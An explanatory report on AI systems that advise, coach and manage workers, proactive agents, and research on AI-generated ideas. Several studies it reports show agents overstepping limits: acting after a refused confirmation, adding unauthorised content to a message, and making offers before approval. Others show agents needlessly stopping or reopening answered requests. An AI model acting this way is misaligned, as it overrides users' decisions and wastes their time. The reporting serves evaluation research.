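# AI that proposes ideas, coaches workers and manages people: how it works, what the evidence shows and who oversees it

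## What separates an AI sounding board, an AI coach and an AI manager?

Employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise and coach workers and, in a few trials, to hire, schedule and dismiss them. Most of the newer systems run on a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then writes text in response to requests. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. By itself, a language model can only write. Developers turn it into an AI agent by giving it tools, such as an email account, files or a payment card, and a goal to pursue over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. A chatbot can draft a letter, but an agent can also look up the address, send the letter and check a week later whether a reply came.

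The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that gathers evidence for governments, uses a similar definition. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on its AI policy site, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. It uses "agentic AI" only for groups of agents that coordinate over longer periods.

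An AI sounding board responds to a person's ideas when asked and has no say over what happens next. An AI coach observes or questions someone and gives feedback to improve their work, but has no power to reward or punish. An AI system becomes a manager once it assigns people work, evaluates them, or decides on their hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal. The roles can usually be told apart by asking who starts the exchange, who decides, and what happens to a worker who ignores the system. Inspecting the software will not settle which role it has, because the same software may fill all three.

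### One late shop assistant, three roles

Suppose that Dana works in a shop that opens at nine, and that she often arrives at ten past.

One evening she tells an AI sounding board that her bus is unreliable and that she is wondering whether to ask for a later start. The system suggests swapping shifts with a colleague, taking an earlier bus or formally requesting different hours, and it helps her word a message to the store manager. She started the conversation and she decides whether to send the message, and if she does nothing, nobody else will know about it.

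An AI coach might contact Dana without being asked. With access to the shop's clock-in times, it could write to her after her third late arrival in a fortnight, ask what keeps going wrong, suggest the earlier bus and check again the following Monday. Dana still decides what to do, and ignoring all the messages doesn't affect her shifts, pay or record.

An AI manager uses the same clock-in times to take Dana off the opening shift, send her a written warning and, if she keeps arriving late, fire her. She can dispute its decisions, and a good system would consider her objections, but she can't safely ignore what it decides.

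Initiative is the weakest of the three tests. The coach wrote to Dana first and was still only a coach, while an AI manager may do nothing until a worker asks for a day off, and then refuse it. What happens to workers who ignore the system is a much better test, and the result can contradict the system's label. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on how employers control workers through software, describes a telecommunications company that gave its salespeople computer-generated recommendations about which customers to pursue. The salespeople could not see what the recommendations were based on, and often disagreed with them. Because their pay depended on commission, they pretended to comply and followed their own judgement. The company ended up firing many of them, so for those workers the software's official advice had in effect been instructions.

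An employer can also move a system from one role to another without changing the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that receive the same machine recommendations. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a human manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and the burden of giving reasons shifts to employees, who must justify any departure from them.

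*Behind the Paper*, an essay whose author also wrote a 2026 article on shared human and AI action, draws the lines a little differently. It sorts such arrangements by initiative, scope of decision, oversight and responsibility. Those categories suit an institution deciding how much to delegate, but they don't separately cover what happens to the person affected, which is often the first thing people at work want to know.

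### What managers do

Managers set goals, assign and monitor work, and evaluate, reward, discipline, hire and dismiss workers. Software can take over some of these activities without the rest. Kellogg and colleagues group them under three headings from Richard Edwards's 1979 account of workplace control: direction, evaluation and discipline. Direction means specifying what needs doing, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work to correct mistakes and find out who is falling short. Discipline means whatever the employer does to secure cooperation, including rewards as well as punishments. Kellogg and colleagues identify two mechanisms that software uses under each heading.

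| Managerial functions | Heading | Mechanisms in software | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals, assign work | Direction | Recommending a course of action; restricting the information or choices a worker has | The scheduling app offers her afternoon shifts only |
| Monitor, evaluate | Evaluation | Recording behaviour; rating it | Clock-in times feed a punctuality score |
| Reward, discipline, hire, dismiss | Discipline | Rewarding; replacing | A high score earns first pick of shifts; a low one ends her contract and opens a vacancy |

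Employers were using software this way well before language models. Kellogg and colleagues describe a large warehouse where a handheld scanner monitored workers, logging lateness and details such as a search through the wrong bin, and evaluated them by turning the record into a score for each person. When someone's score stayed low, the program alerted a human manager, who stepped in to redirect that person.

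*Algorithms as work designers* (Parent-Rocheleau and Parker, 2021) lists six functions that algorithms can perform: monitoring, goal setting, performance management, scheduling, compensation and job termination. The list omits hiring, but Kellogg and colleagues include it under replacement, because an employer who can recruit quickly can also dismiss workers quickly.

### From algorithmic management to AI managers

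All this is usually called algorithmic management, which means using software, with or without AI, to do some or all of what human managers did. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) defines it as using programmed computer procedures to coordinate the work done in an organisation. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* uses a wider definition that includes tools that collect data about workers without processing it. That breadth helps explain why 90% of the American managers in the OECD's survey reported at least one such tool at their firm, though many of these tools don't use AI.

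The logic can be as simple as a fixed rule about lateness. Burleigh (2026), in *Target is starting to track employees’ unexcused lateness and absences*, reported that Target, the American retailer, gives employees points for unexcused lateness and absence and dismisses those who reach 12. Once someone has decided what counts as unexcused, a computer only has to add up the points.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats management by language models as a specialised form of algorithmic management. But an AI manager differs from a points counter in several ways that matter to Dana. One is that she can have a conversation with it. She can tell it that the bus company has cut her route, and it can ask when the change took effect and whether a 9:15 start would solve the problem.

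An AI manager can also write the rules. The AI agent that ran a San Francisco shop wrote its own staff handbook, including a lateness policy, and dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though its operators had to prompt it first, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). In 2022, Baiocco and colleagues had argued that planning would be the hardest part of management to automate, because algorithms could not set strategies and rules on their own. Planning was one of five managerial functions they took from a 1916 list by the French industrialist Henri Fayol, along with staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling. They also thought it impossible in practice for a system to direct, evaluate and discipline workers with no human manager stepping in. This was a fair description of the software of the time, but it no longer holds as a general claim.

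A language model can also handle cases that nobody programmed. Baiocco and colleagues observed that even the most automated platforms of their day, such as those that assign rides and deliveries, relied on people for exceptions and unforeseen situations. If Dana is late because she stopped to help at a road accident, a points system can excuse her only if it has a category for that, whereas a language model can produce a reasonable answer without one. The drawback of this flexibility is that Dana, who can count her own points, cannot work out in advance how a language model will respond to her next excuse.

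*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of an AI manager for office work. Its "Manager Agent" takes a loosely worded goal from a human client and breaks it into a graph of tasks that shows which ones must wait for others. It then assigns the tasks to human and AI workers, follows progress, revises the plan when something goes wrong and reports back to the client. Its commands include inspecting a task's output, adding or removing tasks and sending a worker a message. None of the example commands affects anyone's pay or contract. The agent counts as a manager because it assigns people work, but it has far less power over them than a system that can dismiss them. The paper describes the human role as shifting from "in the loop", where a person must step in for most critical decisions, to "on the loop", where a person sets the objectives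 and supervises while the agent manages the work from moment to moment.

### Who decides, on paper and in practice

The person whose approval a workplace decision needs may not be the person who controls it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. The paper's model shows how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, even when everyone behaves sensibly.

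A boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects. All the projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that doing nothing would be better than picking at random. The boss investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E. The subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, and she approves it. She has no better idea of her own, and she can expect his choice to bring her some fraction α of B. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Before the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect:

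E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The second term, (1 − E) × e, is the probability that the boss rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. In that case the subordinate has real authority, although the boss could overrule him every time.

Suppose an AI system proposes what to do about each late arrival in a chain of shops, and a human manager signs off every proposal. For illustration, say she has time to look properly into one case in ten (E = 0.1), and the system has a worked-out proposal in 95 cases out of 100 (e = 0.95). The system then effectively settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the cases, even though she signs off all of them. If she could look into half the cases, the system's share would drop to about 48%.

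Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. These include a wide span of control (many people reporting to one boss), which makes each person harder to monitor, and urgency, which leaves no time to investigate. Software that produces hundreds of proposals is likely to worsen both problems, so managers can lose control even if they are diligent and nobody chose to hand it over.

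Whether this does harm depends mostly on α. If the system's proposals are nearly always what the manager would have chosen with full information, she loses little by approving them unchecked. In the original model, the subordinate's choices diverge from the boss's because he has his own interests, such as his career or an easier workload. Software has no career, but the argument only needs its proposals to differ systematically from what the boss would want. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) identifies one way this can happen. Companies that sell language models give them "alignment training", which adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. Park put 20 two-option business decisions to several models, including versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the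 circumstances justified a change. In a separate ranking exercise, the training also changed how the model prioritised different groups with a stake in the decision. A shop that wanted the model to balance its customers and staff differently might not achieve that by rewording its instructions.

Park concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The experiments partly support this by showing that a vendor's choices can bias the proposals, but they did not examine how managers approve those proposals.

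People may also defer out of habit, which Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that a system that keeps showing competence, or seems to, can gain informal authority that nobody granted it, because users get used to following its judgement. In the model, a boss who has the facts overrules a bad proposal, but a boss with this habit might approve it anyway.

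According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, human approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. A store manager who gets Dana's clock-in record, her explanation and the alternatives to a warning can give that kind of approval. If the manager gets only a button marked "approve", the system is formally an adviser to the manager but in effect Dana's boss.

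### Several roles at once

Ride-hailing platforms had automated much of a manager's job before any language model was fit to coach anyone, so employers have not simply moved from sounding board to coach to manager as the technology improved. By 2020, Kellogg and colleagues report, these platforms were already matching drivers with passengers, rating the drivers and cutting off those whose ratings fell too low.

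A single system can also fill more than one role. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports six workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined "manager clone agents", systems that learn from a particular manager's messages and past decisions and act on that manager's behalf. The participants came up with four roles for these agents, including standing in for the absent manager and passing on information. Because the scenarios were imagined, they show what people can picture, not what firms have installed. But nothing about the technology prevents one agent from combining roles. An agent in Dana's shop could help her word a request on Monday, coach her on the till on Tuesday and draw up next week's shifts on Wednesday.

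An AI agent that serves as both coach and manager can retain what workers tell it during coaching. Dana might tell her coach that she is late because she has to take her son to school, and that she doesn't expect this to change before the summer. If the same system later decides whether to renew her contract and can draw on that conversation, she has in effect told her manager.

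## How does an AI agent start work that nobody asked for?

A language model runs only when another program sends it text, and it stops after returning an answer. A proactive agent, which decides for itself when to start a task or contact a person, therefore depends on ordinary software that keeps calling the model to check whether there is anything to do.

### From trigger to action

Imagine that the manager of Dana's shop has a proactive agent with access to her email, her calendar and the staff rota. On Tuesday Dana emailed to ask whether they could talk about her hours, and the manager forgot to reply. At six on Thursday morning, the agent goes through these steps:

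1. A trigger starts the process. Here it is a clock, but it could be a new email or a sensor reading.
2. The software retrieves what the model will need, such as notes from earlier runs, recent messages and this week's rota.
3. It sends all this to the model, which lists possible tasks. One is to arrange a meeting with Dana.
4. For each task, the agent chooses whether to act, ask the manager first or stay silent.
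5. If it acts, it uses its tools to find a free half-hour, put the meeting in the calendar and email Dana.
6. It records what it did, so that tomorrow's run doesn't book a second meeting.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of trigger: a request the user has already made, an outside event, and a review the agent starts. The record at the end can hold preferences as well as finished tasks. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses the wearer's location, among other things. If the wearer says they don't care about the bus timetable at a certain stop, the system stores that preference with the place and stays silent the next time they walk past.

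The middle steps can involve a lot of work, as in AutoBuddy, an agent that Microsoft researchers built to test language models (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, *AutoBuddy*, 2026). It first reads the user's recent messages to work out her job and current projects, then searches her email, chats, calendar and files for requests to her and promises she has made. It lists each task with the source message, the name of the person who asked, and a due date marked as stated by someone or inferred by the model. Each task also has a key that identifies the underlying obligation, so that a reminder about the same report doesn't become a second task. Up to this point AutoBuddy can read things but not change them, so it can't send an email before deciding whether it should. It then carries out each task in a separate session with permission to send messages and edit records, and marks the task as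 done, blocked, failed or in need of confirmation.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

The fourth step is the hardest to get right. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a rule for it, applying decision theory to a program called LookOut. LookOut read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

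Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit of acting if she does, and C the cost of acting if she doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. The agent should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as acting when p is above C / (B + C). The agent can act on a weak hunch if a mistake would do little harm, but it needs to be nearly sure if a mistake would do serious harm.

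Here are some made-up figures for the shop manager's agent. Booking the meeting with Dana saves the manager four minutes if she wants it. If she doesn't, she loses six minutes cancelling it and apologising to Dana. Asking first saves her only three minutes if she wants the meeting, because she has to read and answer the question, but she loses only one minute if she doesn't.

| Choice | She wants the meeting | She doesn't | Expected minutes saved if p = 20% | If p = 50% | If p = 90% |
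|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book it | +4 | −6 | −4 | −1 | **+3** |
| Ask first | +3 | −1 | −0.2 | **+1** | +2.6 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

If the agent could only book or stay silent, it should book whenever p is above 6 / (4 + 6), or 60%. If it can also ask, asking is better than staying silent when 3p is more than 1 − p, which means when p is above 25%. Booking is better than asking only when p is above about 83%, so asking is the best choice between 25% and about 83%.

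The range in which asking is best depends on what the manager is doing. While she is serving a queue of customers, an unwanted question might take up three minutes of her time instead of one, and asking would then be best only between 50% and 75%. If it took up more than four and a half minutes, asking would never be best. Horvitz also found that people needed more time with long emails before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering to help with those.

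Estimating p is much harder for a general-purpose agent. LookOut did only scheduling, which it learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant. An agent that might do anything in the manager's inbox has to estimate probabilities and consequences for tasks it has not seen before. *PRISM* (2026) keeps Horvitz's approach but uses two probabilities, that the user needs help and that she would accept it. When the need seems small, or false alarms would do more harm, the system requires a higher probability of acceptance before it offers help. It uses slower, more careful reasoning only for cases close to the threshold.

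A developer can also skip the calculation and tell the model to interrupt only for something urgent. But as Horvitz pointed out, anyone who sets a threshold directly is still assuming something about how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### How developers train and test proactive agents

To train an agent to take the initiative, developers need examples of moments when help was welcome. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected records of people coding, writing and going about daily life. They used a language model to generate more such events, and trained agents to propose tasks in response. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which draws on more than 500 hours of volunteers' computer use, reports that both real training data and long-term memory were crucial to performance.

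The usual score in this field, F1, combines the share of an agent's proposals that are right with the share of real needs it finds. An agent that constantly bothers people can still score well. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) covers 315 moments in people's use of their phones, and a suggestion was called for in 215 of them. A rule that made a suggestion every time, including the 100 times when none was called for, would score 81 out of 100 on F1.

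Some of the methods in that test were barely better than this rule. On two of the language models, three methods raised false alarms at 96 to 100 of the 100 moments that called for silence. On another model, one of those three raised only eight false alarms, but it made a suggestion at only 6% of the moments that called for one. The paper's own method did best overall. On these three models, it raised 21 to 37 false alarms and made a suggestion at 63% to 82% of the right moments. An assistant that interrupts at a fifth or more of the moments when it should stay quiet would still be tiresome.

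Chen and colleagues, who built AutoBuddy, tested how well it could find tasks and finish them. They simulated six months at a company, hid 120 tasks among its employees' messages and records, and ran AutoBuddy on 17 language models. A score of 1 meant that the agent had found and completed every task. The models scored between 0.23 and 0.70, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest.

Across all the runs, the models also raised 1,663 false alarms. In 60% of these they reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% they took on a request meant for a colleague. The overall score doesn't count these errors, so some models look better than they are. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it treated 88% of the finished items on its lists as still open. In a real office, its user's colleagues would keep getting replies to questions that had already been answered.

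Other models were more cautious. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks, but in 41% of its attempts to carry them out it stopped to ask or reported that it was stuck, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Chen and colleagues reasonably count these stops as failures, because the agent had permission for everything and other models managed some of the same tasks without help. Where mistakes are serious, though, the more hesitant model would be the better choice under Horvitz's rule.

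### How people react to interruptions

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 annotators judge 8,000 responses that ten models gave to invented everyday situations. At each moment the agent could stay silent, draw the user's attention to something, prepare something such as a draft, or take an action with outside effects. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded acceptably 73% of the time. Of the responses the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far.

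An agent can exceed its authority by adding a few words to a message. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 also found this restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

Staying silent at the right moments made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the 623 moments where annotators judged both models, the older model intervened 29 percentage points more often, and its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower. Reminders were also acceptable more often when the agent had read something in the user's files or databases (59%, compared with 41% for the rest). These are one-off judgements by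 people who didn't have to use the agent day to day, and Pei and colleagues warn that some users might welcome interventions that others find intrusive.

Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read scenarios, including logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. Participants accepted correct help in only 27% of cases when it competed with the user's current work, but they accepted help that the agent prepared overnight in 98% of cases, even when it needed correcting the next morning. This fits Horvitz's rule, because someone who finds unwanted work in the morning loses little more than the time it takes to delete it.

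Participants were much less forgiving when an agent acted without permission. In one log, a user taking a language class had told her agent to check with her before adding any revision session to her calendar. On day two the agent asked. On day four it added a session without asking and told her afterwards. The details were correct, and the session didn't clash with anything. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when one started to. The participants were reading about somebody else's calendar, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the asymmetry is a good reason for a new agent to start by asking.

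Asking for confirmation only helps if the agent respects the answer. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for phone agents, includes a case in which the agent asked for confirmation and was clearly refused, but then reinterpreted the message in question as spam and blocked its sender anyway.

### Proactive products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers, with the slogan "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation" (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Each night, Pulse did research based on the user's past chats and feedback, and in the morning it showed the results as short visual summaries. With the user's permission, it could also read their Gmail and Google Calendar. Someone who had once asked about city gardening might wake up to advice on which tomatoes to plant (OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*).

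OpenAI began retiring Pulse in June 2026, less than a year after launching it, and moved its users to scheduled tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). The company explained that proactive features had been most useful when they were personal, led to action and let users direct them.

A scheduled task can run once or repeatedly, watch for a change or respond to certain events. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks to be told when her package arrives. ChatGPT does the work while she is away, but she has decided what it should look for. Scheduled tasks directly replaced Pulse, which chose its own topics, so ChatGPT takes less initiative with them than it did with Pulse.

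Other products have gone further. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) opened a research preview of Claude Duet to subscribers on two of its paid plans. In the app, its model Claude "works as a proactive agent". Competitors include OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and an agent from the start-up Instinct (The Economist, *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, 2026). RTL's *ChatGPT Dots, Meta Muse, Claude Duet* (2026) adds Grok Bot and describes these products as personal assistants that can take over everyday tasks. In *Claude Duet vs. ChatGPT Dots*, Bonifacic (2026) compared the two products that December and judged both capable in their own ways.

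Anthropic also sells a version for offices called Claude Tag, which it introduced in June 2026 as a preview for business customers. Claude Tag joins a company's Slack channels. Staff can give it tasks by typing its name, but it also monitors the channels, builds a memory of the conversations, points out news and acts on its own, Quartz (2026) reported. An agent like this works for several people at once, so it has to keep track of who makes which decisions.

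### Why initiative fails over longer periods

Even a single workday among colleagues is difficult for AI agents. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a job in a simulated organisation for one workday, with an inbox, a folder of background material and no assigned task. Other language models played the colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, got through 68% of its workdays without failing a check. When it repeated each workday three times, it succeeded every time on only half of them.

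In one of these workdays, the agent acted as a television programming director after a schedule change had displaced an advertiser's show. In two out of three attempts, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved one. It tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it. The average agent did no better at this kind of discretion than professionals who did the same workdays, although it beat them at everything else.

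If each day were independent, an agent that succeeds on 68% of days would get through a five-day week without a failure about 15% of the time. Ordinary weeks should go better, because Barres and colleagues chose only situations in which at least one leading model had already failed, but even small daily risks add up when nobody checks each step.

Memory is another obstacle. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the software saves it. If the agent in Dana's shop promised her in March that she could start later in the summer, the promise will affect the June rota only if it was saved in a note and a search finds that note. The AI agent that ran the San Francisco shop forgot its own staff handbook. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) argues for searching a user's older records because an agent that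 looks only at its current context will miss things such as a deadline that has already passed.

When someone asks a question, the software can look for the best match in its memory, but a proactive agent has to decide whether anything there is worth mentioning. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) explains that this decision gets harder as the memory grows, because every stored item is another chance of a false match.

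If each irrelevant note has a 1% chance of looking relevant to today's events, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with ten notes (1 − 0.99¹⁰), 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. To keep the chance at 10% with 500 notes, the software would have to make each irrelevant note about 50 times less likely to cause a false alarm, and that stricter filter would miss more of the notes that matter.

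Training adds to the difficulty. Lu and colleagues argued that agents designed to respond to instructions have little capacity to help without them. The same training may also explain why agents interrupt too much once a trigger has activated them. If nearly every example a model learns from contains a request, doing nothing is rarely the right answer, and the model gets little practice at it. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. When Barres and colleagues had models reason for longer, failures to act fell by 30% but failures to hold back fell by only 10%, so too little reasoning doesn't fully explain the problem.

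## How good are the ideas that AI originates?

A proactive agent that interrupts at the right moment still needs something worthwhile to propose. Suppose the manager of Dana's shop asks an AI system how to reduce late arrivals, and it suggests an app that lets staff trade opening shifts. Researchers could ask whether anyone has proposed this before (novelty) and whether people who know retail expect it to work (usefulness). They could ask the system the same question for a hundred shops and count the different ideas it proposes (variety). The shop could also introduce the app and compare late arrivals before and after (results).

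Most experiments only have people rate how novel and useful ideas are, because ratings are easy to collect and results take months. Selecting the best idea from a list is a separate skill. An AI used as a sounding board can leave the selection to the person who asked, but an AI manager that assigns tasks must also choose, and staff then work on whatever it picks.

### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

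In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University collected research ideas from 49 specialists in language technology and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers, who didn't know where each idea came from, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the specialists' ideas.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from specialists. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing whether each idea came from the AI or a specialist.

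| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Specialists' ideas, before | Specialists' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the specialists' ideas on all four measures at the start and lower on all four at the end. The experiment establishes that the AI ideas' scores fell much more. But with only 43 projects, chance could explain the final differences, so the experiment doesn't establish that the specialists had better ideas.

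Changes that the researchers made while carrying out the ideas do not seem to fully explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from AI or a specialist. Six of the AI ideas, and none of the specialists', had called for people to judge the results, and the researchers used cheaper automatic scoring instead. That hurt at least one project, which reviewers had liked for its planned work with native speakers. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the specialists'.

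A better explanation is that reviewers had more information after the experiments. Beforehand, they had to guess whether a method would work, and some gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once results were available, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with existing methods, which almost nobody had raised when they had only the written ideas.

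The scores before the experiments were also a poor guide to the scores after them. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The proposals that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards, so those ratings would have been a bad basis for deciding which AI ideas to fund. The model is now old and the ideas came from one narrow field, so the size of the drop may be different for current systems, but judging ideas on paper is probably still unreliable.

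### Tests with business ideas

Experiments in business have mostly measured what experts think of proposals. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product development problems, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without an AI assistant. People working alone with AI produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones. The assistant largely removed this difference.

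The AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. But the quality scores were ratings of proposals, and that kind of evidence turned out to be misleading at Stanford. The participants also knew their company's products and could reject suggestions that wouldn't work there, so the experiment is better evidence about AI as a sounding board than about AI that acts on its own ideas.

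Aristotle is a system designed for business strategy. It leads managers through an explicit theory of why a plan should create value, then helps them test and revise it. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a trial in which 976 managers, recruited online, worked on a strategic problem. One group had no AI, another used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, and a third used a version of Aristotle with three specialised agents instead of the full ten.

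The ordinary chatbot modestly improved quality, as rated by experts, but Aristotle did not on average. Experienced managers wrote better strategies with Aristotle without becoming overconfident, while highly educated participants became more confident without doing better work. An effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an average effect, because a researcher who compares enough subgroups will usually find one that benefited. Both kinds of AI raised managers' confidence and their expectations of success, even among people whose strategies had not improved, which is a reason not to judge such a system by how its users feel.

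### Many ideas, but little variety

An AI assistant can improve each person's work and still leave a group with fewer distinct ideas. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly than stories written without AI, but theirs were also more similar to one another.

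A much larger test with newer models supports the same conclusion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six language models read the scientific literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with papers that human researchers published in the same four fields in 2026. To measure variety, they split each proposal into five parts, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, and counted how many also appeared in the most similar proposals. Proposals with fewer shared parts scored higher.

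The human papers scored between 84% and 88% on variety. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 13% and 19% when told only that they were researchers in the field. With the same model, agents scored between 52% and 63% when each received a topic and could look up what earlier agents had proposed. Much of the sameness therefore comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly, and a company can reduce it by giving each copy a different starting point.

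More variety did not make the proposals much more like human research. The agents often chose the same problems as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. On a measure of how well proposals matched the ideas in human papers, the agents' proposals averaged 18% of the score that human papers got when compared with one another. Populations up to 17 times larger didn't eliminate this difference.

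Zhong and colleagues tested whether the ideas that no human had pursued were brilliant ones that everybody had missed. They asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing their source. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst, which suggests that most were weaker. The comparison puts the AI at somewhat of a disadvantage, because researchers had abandoned their failed ideas before publishing, while the agents had no chance to abandon any. Several of the models were also small and cheap.

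If every store manager in a chain asks the same model about lateness and gets the same suggestion, the shift-trading app, the chain learns whether the app works but not whether something else would have worked better.

### When an agent can try everything

AI does far better when it can test its ideas quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the results so far, propose a training method, run it for about half an hour, receive a score and share it with the others.

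For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours developing each one. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be inflated. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias. They also ran a separate test that the agents never saw, in which the leading method beat the untrained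 model for all ten faults. The improvements were therefore real, but the size of the lead over the human ideas remains uncertain.

Variety also mattered less here. The agents' proposals became slightly more alike over time, but their scores kept rising. An agent that gets a reliable score every half-hour can improve one decent idea step by step, so it doesn't need to start with a wide range of ideas.

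*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a fairer comparison because people could also learn from their results. It gives a person or a model a fixed research problem and up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The person or model decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent does the programming for both. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time (a speed advantage of 2.3 times, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

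In both experiments, someone had already chosen the problem and a way to measure success. The agents could propose many bad ideas and still use the scores to identify the good one.

### When an agent has to choose in advance

Models choose much less well without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the models' choices had to be compared with human opinion, and experts often disagree on such questions. At first, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and where the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

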